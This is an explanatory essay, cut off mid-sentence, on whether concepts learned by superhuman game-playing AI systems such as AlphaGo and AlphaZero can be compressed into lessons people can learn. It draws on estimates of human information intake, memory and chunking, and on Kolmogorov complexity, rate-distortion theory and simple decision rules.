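# Whether superhuman machine concepts can be compressed into forms humans can learn

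## What it means to compress a machine's concept for a human learner

Some AI systems do a task better than any human expert, and part of their advantage may come from knowledge that no person has. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained AI systems arrive at their outputs, have begun to ask whether people could learn that knowledge. This is difficult because a trained neural network stores what it has learned in a very large collection of numbers, while a person has limited memory and perhaps a few hours to study. Someone therefore has to condense the knowledge before people can learn it, and the condensed version may leave out the part that made it valuable.

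Researchers often cite a single move in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. As DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), professional commentators first thought move 37 of the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win. Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his reply, lost the game, and later lost the match four games to one. The move persuaded him that AlphaGo was creative. AlphaGo gave no explanation for it. Its networks produce probabilities for moves and estimates of who will win, and a player cannot tell from those numbers why a stone belongs on a particular point.

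DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, traces this figure to a network within the program that learned to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. The figure therefore measures how rarely such players would choose the move, not how hard it is to understand, though people often repeat it as a measure of how alien the move was. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the same odds for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee found during play and which helped him win.

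### Three sources of superhuman performance

A machine can beat people even if they can learn nothing from it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) names three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing human knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. It sets the first aside and calls the other two "superhuman knowledge".

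Computing power is set aside here because a lesson can't give a student more speed. In principle, a Go player could solve the game by listing every continuation and working backwards from the end, assuming that each side picks its best move. A student can learn that procedure in a few minutes but will never be fast enough to use it. By Dean's figures, a game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives a tree of roughly 10^360 nodes. Early chess engines were close to this extreme because people wrote in the chess knowledge and the machine's advantage came from examining far more variations than any player could. New reasoning and new knowledge are different because a lesson might teach the student something they lack and could then use at human speed.

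Real systems mix the three. In AlphaGo, an imitation network suggested moves, a value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and a search procedure looked ahead along the promising lines. Dean notes that pattern recognition alone did not produce superhuman play. The boundary between calculating and knowing is also blurry, since the value network learned to evaluate a single board by training on 30 million games that the program played against itself.

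AlphaGo's imitation network gave move 37 almost no support, so presumably the value estimates and the search overrode it, but it is unclear how much each contributed. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google and a co-author of the AlphaZero paper, warned her audience at the start of a Stanford lecture, *Model Interpretability & Editing* (2023), that by the end they still would not know how AlphaGo had made the move. Schut and colleagues treat it as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines have. That is plausible, but if the move came mostly from search, it is closer to a fact about one position than a general concept, and a Go player could memorise it without playing any better in the next game.

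### Concepts, representations and compression

Learning a concept would make a player stronger. Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" that is useful for some task and minimal, meaning that it leaves out irrelevant information. In their example, a person who has grasped what a beak is can find the beak on a bird they have never seen. The ability to handle new cases matters most here, so a concept is a unit of knowledge that someone can apply to cases of a task beyond those it came from. Forty memorised chess positions, with the best move for each, are not a concept. A superhuman concept is one that a machine uses and that no human expert has yet.

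Machines store concepts in a form that students can't learn from. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which encodes it as a list of numbers called a latent representation. In AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned chess only by playing itself, one of the late layers encodes every chess position as 16,384 numbers. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on such a list, most of them zero, and they search for concepts in that form. They call this a strong assumption and accept that it may miss some concepts. Even where it holds, a grandmaster would learn nothing about chess from reading the weights.

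In computing, lossless compression shortens something so that the receiver can rebuild the original exactly, as with a ZIP archive, while lossy compression gives up some accuracy for a shorter result, as with a JPEG photograph. A lesson compresses a concept in a related sense, but the learner has to rebuild only the choices that follow from the 16,384 numbers, not the numbers themselves. One simple measure of the loss is the share of unseen cases in which the learner, after the lesson, still chooses differently from the machine. If a player matches the machine in 90 of 100 new positions, the loss is 0.1. A lossless lesson would bring it to zero across every case the concept covers. The measure is crude because it counts a move that is nearly as good the same as a blunder, and it treats the machine's choice as always correct.

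Chess teachers have long used lossy compression. Beginners learn that a queen is worth nine points and that a knight and a bishop together are worth six, so giving up the queen for the pair is a bad trade. The rule is quick to learn but fails in some positions. Schut and colleagues describe one in which AlphaZero makes this trade for no immediate gain and gets a better position in the long run.

How short a lesson can be also depends on what the learner already knows. Someone who knows the word "beak" needs only that word, while someone who doesn't needs a sentence and probably a drawing. For the same reason, a concept's description length (the number of bits in its shortest statement) depends on the language used to state it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing human words are inadequate for machine concepts and that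 people should coin new ones. In their view, a good new word is general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to convey precise information, which is roughly what any useful compression must achieve.

### Four tests of having learned a concept

"Learning" a concept can mean several things, and people who disagree about whether humans can learn from machines sometimes have different ones in mind. At least four tests are worth keeping apart:

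- Recognising: the person can tell whether the concept is present in a case in front of them.
- Applying: the person uses the concept to choose well in cases that the lesson did not contain, without the machine.
- Stating: the person can put the concept into words that are accurate enough to be of use.
- Passing it on: a second person, who learns only from the first, can apply the concept too.

The word *jeong*, from Kim's own language, Korean, shows that applying a concept, stating it and teaching it are different abilities. In a December 2023 talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim tried to explain the word to an audience that mostly did not know it. She described *jeong* as a feeling somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow, so there is no *jeong* at first sight. A Korean speaker recognises it between two old neighbours and easily applies the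 word to a friendship they heard about a minute ago. Stating what it means is harder, and teaching it is harder still. Kim said that she would have to tell an outsider a lot about Korean culture before they truly understood. Her listeners could repeat the definition after the talk, but probably few of them could have said with any confidence whether two of their colleagues had *jeong*.

The gap between stating a concept and applying it also exists outside words for feelings. Kim mentioned trained statisticians who can solve a problem correctly when they write out the mathematics but misjudge the same kind of problem by intuition. Whether they pass the test of applying the concept depends on having time and paper.

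Of the four, applying defines transfer, because it means that a person can use the machine's concept, without the machine, on cases that were not in the lesson. It is the easiest to score, and a chess player can pass without being able to explain the concept. Schut and colleagues tested grandmasters this way, on positions the players had not seen before, and say that the concepts are difficult to label in words without oversimplifying. But applying a concept is not enough to keep it in a profession. If the people who learned it from the machine cannot teach it, each new generation has to learn it from the machine again.

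Move 37 does badly by this standard. Kim said in the 2023 talk that people can perhaps make sense of the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but do not quite understand how to generalise it. If so, Go players by then had a long commentary on one position but had not learned the concept behind the move, supposing there is one.

### Kim's two overlapping sets

Much of this research is organised around a picture from Kim's 2022 keynote at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference. Two overlapping circles show what humans represent (H) and what machines represent (M). The overlap, M ∩ H, holds what both represent, H − M holds what only humans represent, and M − H holds what only machines represent. Kim places move 37 in M − H. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she described the goal as a language between humans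 and AI that would enlarge the overlap. She expected that this language would probably resemble no human one, and that different tasks would need different languages.

There is good evidence that human and machine concepts overlap. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and was never rewarded for playing like a human. The evidence for concepts that only machines have is less direct, because nobody can check a concept against everything people know.

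The circles also don't distinguish between concepts that people have not learned yet and concepts that they could not learn at all. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero paper, Schut and colleagues say that they use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably. But what people know today is a small part of what they could learn to represent with teaching, so M − H may contain both kinds of concept.

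Schut and colleagues hypothesize optimistically that M − H exists and that people can learn from it, which would move part of it into the overlap. In the 2023 version, they use stronger wording, describing AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied the range of tasks that a learner can manage only with guidance. They recruited four past and present world chess champions partly because concepts in M − H might fall within that range for such strong players, even if not for anyone else.

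Teaching people a machine's concepts matters for both expertise and oversight. A doctor who learned the reasons behind a machine's better diagnoses could build on them, which is not possible with the diagnoses alone. People who lack a system's concepts are also poorly placed to judge what it does. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) warn in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that rapid progress in language models may outpace human understanding.

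The opposing expectation is that some of M − H will stay outside H, and Kim herself holds a version of it. At the 2023 talk, an audience member asked why anyone should expect H to grow enough to cover everything important, including concepts that bear on safety. Kim answered that M and H will never coincide, because people do not have time to learn all of M and some of it may be impossible for current human intelligence to understand. The shortage of time means that people must choose what to learn, but someone could still learn any single concept. Only the claim about intelligence implies untransferable knowledge, which is useful machine knowledge that no teaching method could give to people within human limits.

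Both expectations can be true, because one is about some of the concepts in M − H and the other is about the rest. Teaching experiments can settle only part of the question. The grandmasters whom Schut and colleagues tested improved on 8 of 13 concepts, which supports the optimistic hypothesis for those eight, though on only a few puzzles each. The results for the other five show very little, since a longer or better lesson might have worked. Showing that a concept is untransferable would require an argument from the limits of the learner. The AI researcher Donald Michie had this kind of argument in mind when he used the name "human window" for the range of machine representations that a person can both understand and carry out.

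## How much a person can take in, remember and use

Whether a machine's concept falls inside Michie's human window depends on limits that psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to measure. People take in new information slowly, forget much of it, and can do only a little calculation in their heads when they use what they remember. A concept may be within one of these limits but exceed another, as with rules that are short enough to fit on a postcard but take a computer to apply.

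### Intake at about ten bits per second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. A reader can often guess the next letter in English, so each character carries only about 1 bit on average, compared with five or six bits if all the keys on a keyboard were equally likely. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

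The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. Hitting the right key after 91 milliseconds rather than 92 doesn't change the text, so it adds no information. The information is I = H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do next and H(A|C) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. H(A|C) is zero for a typist who makes no errors.

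Memorising is also slow, so slow fingers do not explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before starting to solve it, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Memory champions reach similar rates. One memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards at about 18 bits per second, and another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. These contests resemble a lesson more than typing does, because competitors have to remember what they see, though only for minutes.

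Speech seems to be faster. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading the same 15 texts in 17 languages and found an average of about 39 bits per second. Languages that pack more into each syllable, such as Vietnamese, tend to be spoken more slowly, so the rates are similar. However, the calculation used very little context, measuring only how predictable a syllable is from its neighbour within the same word. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to predict each word of recorded English conversations from roughly the previous half-minute, and got about 13 bits per second. "Protein" is a surprising word by itself, but much less so at the end of a sentence about the benefits of eating fish. Most of the gap between 39 and 13 therefore seems to come from how much the listener can predict,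 and the lower figure is the better guide to how much new information a lecture conveys.

Critics have mostly questioned what the 10-bit figure covers. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that he found Zheng and Meister's argument convincing for conscious tasks. But he said they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a critique in 2025. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, dispute the idea of a constant rate. When people tracked a moving target, the information they used to correct their errors rose with the difficulty of the task, which is consistent with people spending more effort when a task demands it. *The Capacity of Cognitive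 Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives a lower estimate of 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the process that directs thought towards a goal.

Sauerbrei's objection matters little for a concept that a teacher explains in words, but it could matter more for one that people learn by looking at thousands of examples, as radiologists do. Zheng and Meister doubt that much information enters the brain unnoticed. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to a narrower range of angles, a change of only about 2 bits. But that experiment involved a simple statistic of the whole visual scene, so it is weak evidence of how much a radiologist absorbs from a career of looking at scans. For such skills, the rough figure of 10 bits per second could be too low.

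### Working memory and chunks

New information must first pass through working memory, which holds material for immediate use. *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* puts the limit of working memory at four to seven unrelated spoken or signed items. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that this limit applies to items rather than bits. People can repeat about as many words as binary digits, although a word carries around 10 bits and a binary digit carries one. Someone who learns to treat a group of things as a single item, which psychologists call a chunk, can therefore hold much more information.

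The best-known evidence comes from chess. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. In positions from real games, the master replaced about 16 pieces, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one item, rather than having a better memory in general. The main result has held up well, although the study had only three players and a later review by Fernand Gobet and Simon found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

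Simon and a colleague estimated that a chess master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. If the number is 50,000 and all are equally likely, naming one conveys nearly 16 bits, so seven chunks carry about 110 bits, compared with 7 bits for seven binary digits. Treating the chunks as equally likely is a simplification, but the calculation shows why a grandmaster is a better student for a chess machine than an intelligent beginner. A concept that combines four patterns the grandmaster already knows fits easily into working memory, while the beginner has to learn the patterns first, which may take years. If a machine concept were built from patterns that no player has learned, the grandmaster would have to learn them first too.

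### Long-term memory

Zheng and Meister give two upper bounds on how much long-term memory can hold, both far above what anyone reaches. One, based on the number of connections between neurons, is about 50 terabytes. The other, based on intake, is much lower, because someone who absorbed 10 bits every second, day and night for 100 years, would collect less than 4 gigabytes.

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated how quickly people add information to very long-term memory and how quickly they lose it. He separately worked out how much information certain feats of memory require. His estimates were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, for everything a normal adult has learned and still remembers. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* favours this approach over counting the brain's connections, because the brain is highly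 redundant and the count does not show how many connections contribute to memory. The main qualification is that Landauer's estimates do not measure capacity, as he stated in the title of a follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). An adult who remembers 125 megabytes might have room for far more.

For most purposes, people are limited in learning a machine's concepts by how slowly they commit information to memory, not by how much they can store. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an average English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, most of them about what words mean. Spread over 18 years, that is nearly 2,000 bits a day. At 10 bits per second, a person could take in 2,000 bits in just over three minutes,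 yet children hear language all day. They hear the same words again and again, and must work out what each one means from many uses.

### Why some categories are harder to learn than others

Two concepts can contain the same amount of information, yet one can be much harder to learn. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins showed this with eight objects that differed in three ways, for instance large or small, black or white, and square or round. Participants had to learn which four objects belonged to a category. There are 70 ways to choose four objects from eight, so specifying the category takes only about 6 bits, which a person can absorb in less than a second. Participants learned some categories easily, but others took them many attempts and mistakes.

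The psychologist Jacob Feldman proposed an explanation in *Nature* in 2000. He measured each category by the shortest logical formula that describes it, using only "and", "or" and "not", and counted how many times the formula mentions a feature. "Large" has a length of 1. "Large and black, or small and white" has a length of 4. The hardest of the 1961 categories contains the objects with an odd number of the properties large, black and square, and its shortest formula has a length of 10:

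(large and ((black and square) or (white and round))) or (small and ((black and round) or (white and square)))

Feldman tested 76 categories of objects with three or four such features. He showed participants the members and non-members of a category together for a limited time, then asked them to classify the objects one by one. They made more errors as the formula grew longer, and fewer when the category was the smaller group of objects rather than the larger one. These two factors together explained about half of the variation in accuracy between categories.

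Later work weakened the link. Ronaldo Vigo showed in 2006 that some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible. Feldman had given one of the 1961 categories a length of 6, but "large and black, or small and square" describes a category of the same type with a length of 4. That is also the length of "large and black, or small and white", which people had found easier, so the corrected lengths no longer predict the 1961 order of difficulty. Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues found in 2013 that part of this order also depends on the instructions, because the easier category loses much of its advantage when participants aren't encouraged to look for a rule.

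The measure also depends on which logical words are available. With a single symbol for "an odd number of", the formula for the hardest category shrinks from 10 mentions to 3, yet people still find that category the hardest. Formula length therefore predicts difficulty only in a language close to the one people think in, which complicates defining a description length for human learners. The experiments used tiny categories and short lessons, so they don't rule out that someone could learn a formula of length 50 in a year, especially if they can turn parts of it into chunks.

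### Knowing a plan and being able to use it

A person who has learned a concept knows enough to settle new cases in principle, but may not be able to execute it, which means doing the work each case requires. Most adults know how to multiply two ten-digit numbers, for example, but very few can do it in their heads, because the method takes 100 small multiplications and produces a long list of intermediate results. With pencil and paper, the task is only tedious. What a person can execute therefore depends on the time and tools available as well as on what they know.

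A standard attack in chess raises the same problem. One player gives up a bishop to capture the pawn in front of the opponent's castled king, then attacks with a knight and the queen. Club players learn the idea in an afternoon, but they have to look ahead in each game to see whether it works, because the king may escape or another piece may arrive in time to defend. The attack can work in one position and fail in a similar one.

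Looking ahead in chess is slow partly because people do it one line at a time. Zheng and Meister cite psychological research which found that even grandmasters never consider possible moves in parallel. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people cannot run many thoughts at once. Suppose a player wants to look three moves ahead for each side and considers three candidates at every turn. That makes 3^6, or 729, lines of play. At five seconds each, the player needs about an hour, but in a serious game they have perhaps three minutes per move.

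Good judgement can replace much of this work. One strong reply is enough to reject a bad move, so a player who always examined the best move first could check 53 lines instead of 729, in about four and a half minutes. A lesson on which moves to consider first would then let someone carry out a plan they had previously only understood.

Machines can also replace search with recognition, but this does not necessarily make their methods easier for people. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without explicitly searching through future moves. It has 270 million parameters, which are numbers set during training. Even a person who had memorised them all could not play by following the network's procedure, because using each parameter just once, at ten seconds per multiplication,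 would take about 85 years. People can use what this network has learned only if someone finds a different procedure that takes far less calculation and leads to mostly the same moves.

### A budget of 45 megabytes

These estimates allow a rough comparison between a human career and a machine. Suppose that a player studies chess for 10,000 hours, or 20 hours a week for nearly ten years, and takes in 10 bits every second:

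10 bits/s × 3,600 s/hour × 10,000 hours = 3.6 × 10^8 bits ≈ 45 megabytes

At 16 bits per parameter, a common choice, the chess network takes up 540 megabytes, 12 times the player's budget. A person taking in 10 bits per second would need 120,000 hours to read it all. On these figures, a lifetime of full-time study would not be enough to learn everything the network contains.

But the 540-megabyte file size almost certainly exaggerates how much chess knowledge the network contains. Engineers can often round a network's parameters to fewer bits with little effect on its performance, and different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. If each parameter held 1 bit that mattered for choosing moves, the total would be 34 megabytes, which fits within the budget. Some of the content may not be general knowledge either. The network plays much worse in Chess960, a variant that shuffles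 the starting positions of the pieces, and Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that it relies on memorised patterns from standard chess.

The estimate of 45 megabytes for the player is also too high. It is more than a third of everything that an adult remembers by Landauer's estimate, and it assumes that the player learns something new in every second of study and forgets none of it, which no player does. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 12.5 million bits for language, spread over the waking hours of 18 years, comes to about 0.03 bits per second. At that rate, a player would retain about 150 kilobytes from 10,000 hours of study. A serious chess student should do better, because children do much else in their waking hours, but the true figure could still be far below 45 megabytes.

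However, a lesson can leave out what the learner already knows. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a few words can call on a large body of knowledge that speaker and listener share. A coach who says "minority attack" to a chess master brings to mind a whole plan for advancing a few pawns against a larger group, which a beginner would need a chapter to learn. Some of what the chess network encodes is also familiar to a master, who needs no lesson on it. Lomasov and colleagues could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to about 85 percent accuracy in the network's early layers. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, so a teacher might find fewer familiar ideas there to build on.

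A person doesn't have to learn a whole network to benefit from it. Suppose that one of the concepts Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero used 100 of the layer's 16,384 numbers. Each would take 14 bits to identify and might take another 8 for a rough weight, making 2,200 bits in all. A person could take in that list within four minutes but would learn nothing new about chess, because the weights are useless without a way to compute the 100 numbers from the board. The time in a useful lesson goes into replacing those numbers with patterns that a player can see.

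## When a short description exists, and what is lost in shortening

Some of what a network has learned can be described briefly without losing anything, but any short description of the rest leaves something out, and it matters how much.

### A table that one rule replaces

In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. With three heaps of zero to seven objects each, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 positions. If both sides play perfectly, the player to move loses in 64 of them and wins in the other 448. A computer can work backwards from the empty board and record each result as one bit in a 512-entry table.

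Charles Bouton, a mathematician at Harvard, published a rule in 1901 that makes the table unnecessary. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, and adds each column without carrying, so that two 1s make 0. If every column comes to 0, the player to move is in a losing position. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, which add up to 000, so the player to move loses against correct play. Heaps of 1, 4 and 7 are 001, 100 and 111, which add up to 010, so the player to move can win. The winning move is to take two objects from the heap of 7, which leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5 that add up to 000.

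The rule works because a move changes exactly one heap, so any move from a total of 000 produces a different total. From any other total, a player can reach 000 by finding the leftmost column that adds to 1, picking a heap with a 1 in that column, and reducing it to the size that makes every column even. A player who keeps leaving 000 will eventually leave the empty board, which also adds up to 000, and win.

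Bouton's rule is right in all 512 positions and also works for larger heaps. With heaps of up to 1,023 objects, the table would need more than a billion entries, while the rule stays the same. Another exact description lists the 64 lost positions as those with one empty heap and two equal ones, plus those whose heaps match one of seven triples in any order (1-2-3, 1-4-5, 1-6-7, 2-4-6, 2-5-7, 3-4-7 and 3-5-6). Someone could memorise this list in a few minutes and play perfectly with heaps of up to seven objects, but only the binary rule is a concept, because the list doesn't cover larger heaps.

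### Why most tables have no short rule

Suppose someone fills in the 512 entries by tossing a coin. There are 2^512 possible tables. A description that saves more than 10 bits has at most 501 bits. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) points out that there are 2^(n+1) − 1 binary strings of up to n bits, so there are fewer than 2^502 such descriptions. Each can describe only one table, so together they cover less than 2^502 / 2^512, or 1 in 1,024, of the tables. This holds for any description language, provided that people choose it before they see the table. For nearly all coin-toss tables, a student can do little better than memorise the entries.

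Useful knowledge differs from a table of coin tosses, in which the entries a student has seen give no clue to the rest. A network that plays chess well in positions that weren't in its training data must therefore have learned some regularity. The 540-megabyte chess network is already a very short description compared with a list of all the positions it can handle.

But a table can have some regularity and still have no short rule. Suppose 64 lost positions are scattered at random among the 512. Because most entries are wins, the table can be stored in about 274 bits. It has no other regularity to exploit, so those 274 bits are still a list of arbitrary exceptions. A chess network could be similar on a much larger scale, with some broad principles and megabytes of particulars. We can't tell from the counting argument whether it is, because training does not pick networks at random.

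### Kolmogorov complexity and the learner's prior knowledge

Kolmogorov complexity is the standard measure of how far something can be compressed. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, defines it as the length of the shortest program from which a computer can rebuild the original. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) contrasts two strings. One repeats "01" n times, and its description grows by only about log₂(n) bits as the string gets longer. The other, 011001011010110101, may have no description much shorter than itself. For a truly random string, the shortest program is essentially the string plus a command to print it.

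The length of the shortest program that produces a string depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the difference is less than a constant that is the same for every string, because a program in one language can begin with a fixed-length translator for the other. This difference is negligible for a file of several gigabytes, but it may be larger than a lesson itself, as when a student has to learn binary before hearing Bouton's rule for Nim.

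Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x|y), deals with this. It is the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is available for free. If y is everything the learner already knows, K(x|y) is an idealised length for the lesson on x. A programmer who knows the operation XOR, which is the name for adding binary digits without carrying, needs only to hear "XOR the heaps, and zero loses". A beginner can take the longer route because, apart from a small correction,

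K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x|y)

so learning y first and then x is always one way to reach x. The detour is worth more if y helps with many other lessons, as binary does.

Kolmogorov complexity does not account for how long the program takes to run. Perfect chess therefore has a low complexity, because a page or two of code can hold the rules and an instruction to search every continuation. The endgame tables that players have tried to turn into rules have a low complexity for the same reason. As with Go, nobody could carry out such a search. The shortest description a person could apply may be far longer than the Kolmogorov complexity, and for some knowledge no such description may exist.

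### Why a failed search proves little

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose such a program existed and was 10,000 bits long. A few hundred more bits of instructions could make it go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above one million bits. The whole program would be less than 11,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no such program can exist. The argument is a version of Berry's paradox, about "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twenty words", a phrase that names the number in only eleven.

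Running every program shorter than the string to see which ones print it won't reliably find the shortest description, because some programs never stop and there is no general way to distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. Finding a 200-bit description shows that the complexity is at most about 200 bits, but failing to find a shorter one, even after years, doesn't show that none exists.

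If a team extracts a concept from a network and cannot state it briefly, the concept may have no short description, or the team may have failed to find one. Even the tiny categories in Feldman's experiments had shorter formulas than the ones he published, which Vigo pointed out six years later. A computer can rule out short descriptions of a restricted kind, for example by checking every formula with up to five terms and finding that none fits. But a formula with six terms might still fit, as might one with five terms that uses a word missing from the original vocabulary.

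### Shortening with some loss

A learner who accepts some mistakes can make do with a shorter description. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, from 1959, gives the best possible exchange between the two. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per case that keeps the average loss at or below D:

R(D) = min I(X; Y), over all ways of producing Y from X with average loss ≤ D

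Here X is the original, Y is the learner's version, and I(X; Y) is their mutual information, the number of bits that Y carries about X. For a coin-toss table, if the loss is the share of wrong entries, the formula becomes

R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

With 10 percent of entries wrong, R(D) is 0.53 bits per entry, so 512 entries need about 272 bits. With 25 percent wrong, they need about 97 bits. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long tables. Even a table with no pattern can be described much more briefly if some errors are acceptable, so a short lesson that reproduces most of a machine's answers doesn't prove that the learner has found a pattern.

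The result also depends on what counts as a loss. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) notes that the choice of loss determines which details a bounded agent retains. In Nim, the claim "the player to move always wins" uses no information about the position, yet it is right in 448 of the 512 positions, an error rate of 12.5 percent. It doesn't help a player, who has to find the 64 exceptions and leave the opponent in one of them.

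*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) measures loss by regret, the value someone gives up by acting on the shortened description. To have zero regret, a description only needs to distinguish situations that call for different actions. A doctor who would prescribe the same drug for two infections can group them together, however different they look under a microscope. If some regret is tolerable, the doctor can also group infections with different best drugs, as long as one drug works nearly as well as the best one for each.

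Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, apply the same mathematics to policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. They define a policy's complexity as the mutual information between situations and actions. It is zero for someone who behaves the same way everywhere and highest for someone who acts differently in each situation. The policy that earns the most reward within a given complexity has the form

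π(a|s) ∝ exp[βQ(s, a) + log P(a)]

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in situation s, P(a) is how often the person takes that action overall, and β sets how much the situation counts. With a small β, the person mostly repeats their most common action.

One of their examples has three situations and three actions. Two situations share the same best action, and the third has its own. If all three are equally common, a person who always takes the shared action earns two thirds of the reward using zero bits of information. Earning all of it takes 0.92 bits per decision, but 90 percent takes only 0.45, so the last tenth of the reward takes about as much information as the rest. Curves of reward against information often have this shape, which is the main reason a lossy lesson can be worthwhile.

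People seem to simplify in roughly this way without instruction. Lai and Gershman had 200 online participants learn which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one condition, two of the pictures had two keys that always earned a reward, and one of those keys worked for all three pictures. Participants preferred the shared key, although the other key earned the same reward. When the time limit fell from two seconds to one, their choices depended less on the picture and earned less reward. The preference for the shared key was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, and the task was much simpler than chess.

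The mental effort of following a policy also seems to grow faster than the policy's complexity. In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) compared several formulas for this effort across four experiments. A quadratic formula fitted best, which means that doubling a policy's complexity would quadruple the effort. They chose this analysis after collecting the data, so the quadratic relationship needs confirming. If it holds, students who have learned a detailed rule may still fall back on a cruder one when the stakes are low.

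### How much accuracy simple rules keep

R(D) describes the best trade-off in theory, and researchers have measured what particular short rules lose in real decisions. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) studied 165,000 criminal cases in which a judge decided whether to release a defendant before trial or set bail. Their rule adds a score for age to a score for previous failures to appear in court, and a judge following it releases anyone whose total is below 10.5. A 23-year-old who has missed one court date gets 6 + 6 = 12 points, so the judge would set bail. A 40-year-old who has missed two gets 2 + 8 = 10, so the judge would release them.

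This rule did almost exactly as well as a random forest, a model that combined 1,000 decision trees and used 64 facts about each case. The judges released 69 percent of defendants, and 13.3 percent of all defendants failed to appear. Jung and colleagues estimated that the rule would release 84 percent, with a failure rate of 13.6 percent. They had to estimate because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. When they allowed for an unrecorded factor that doubled or halved the odds of failing to appear, the estimate typically changed by about half a percentage point.

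Jung and colleagues then built similar rules for 22 public datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and heart disease. Each rule used at most five features, with whole-number weights from −3 to 3. They scored the rules by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The rules averaged 87 percent, about the same as a standard statistical model, logistic regression, using all the features. Random forests averaged 92 percent. The simple rules therefore put 13 percent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8 percent for random forests, an increase of more than half.

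The rules are short. The datasets had 38 features on average, so naming five of them takes 19 bits, and choosing one of seven possible weights for each takes another 14. This 33-bit total is a conditional length, because it assumes that the user already knows what each feature means and can measure it.

Part of the explanation is that a yes-or-no decision tolerates sloppy scores. An error in the score matters only if it moves a case across the dividing line. Jung and colleagues model the simplification as random noise added to the scores of a fuller model and derive

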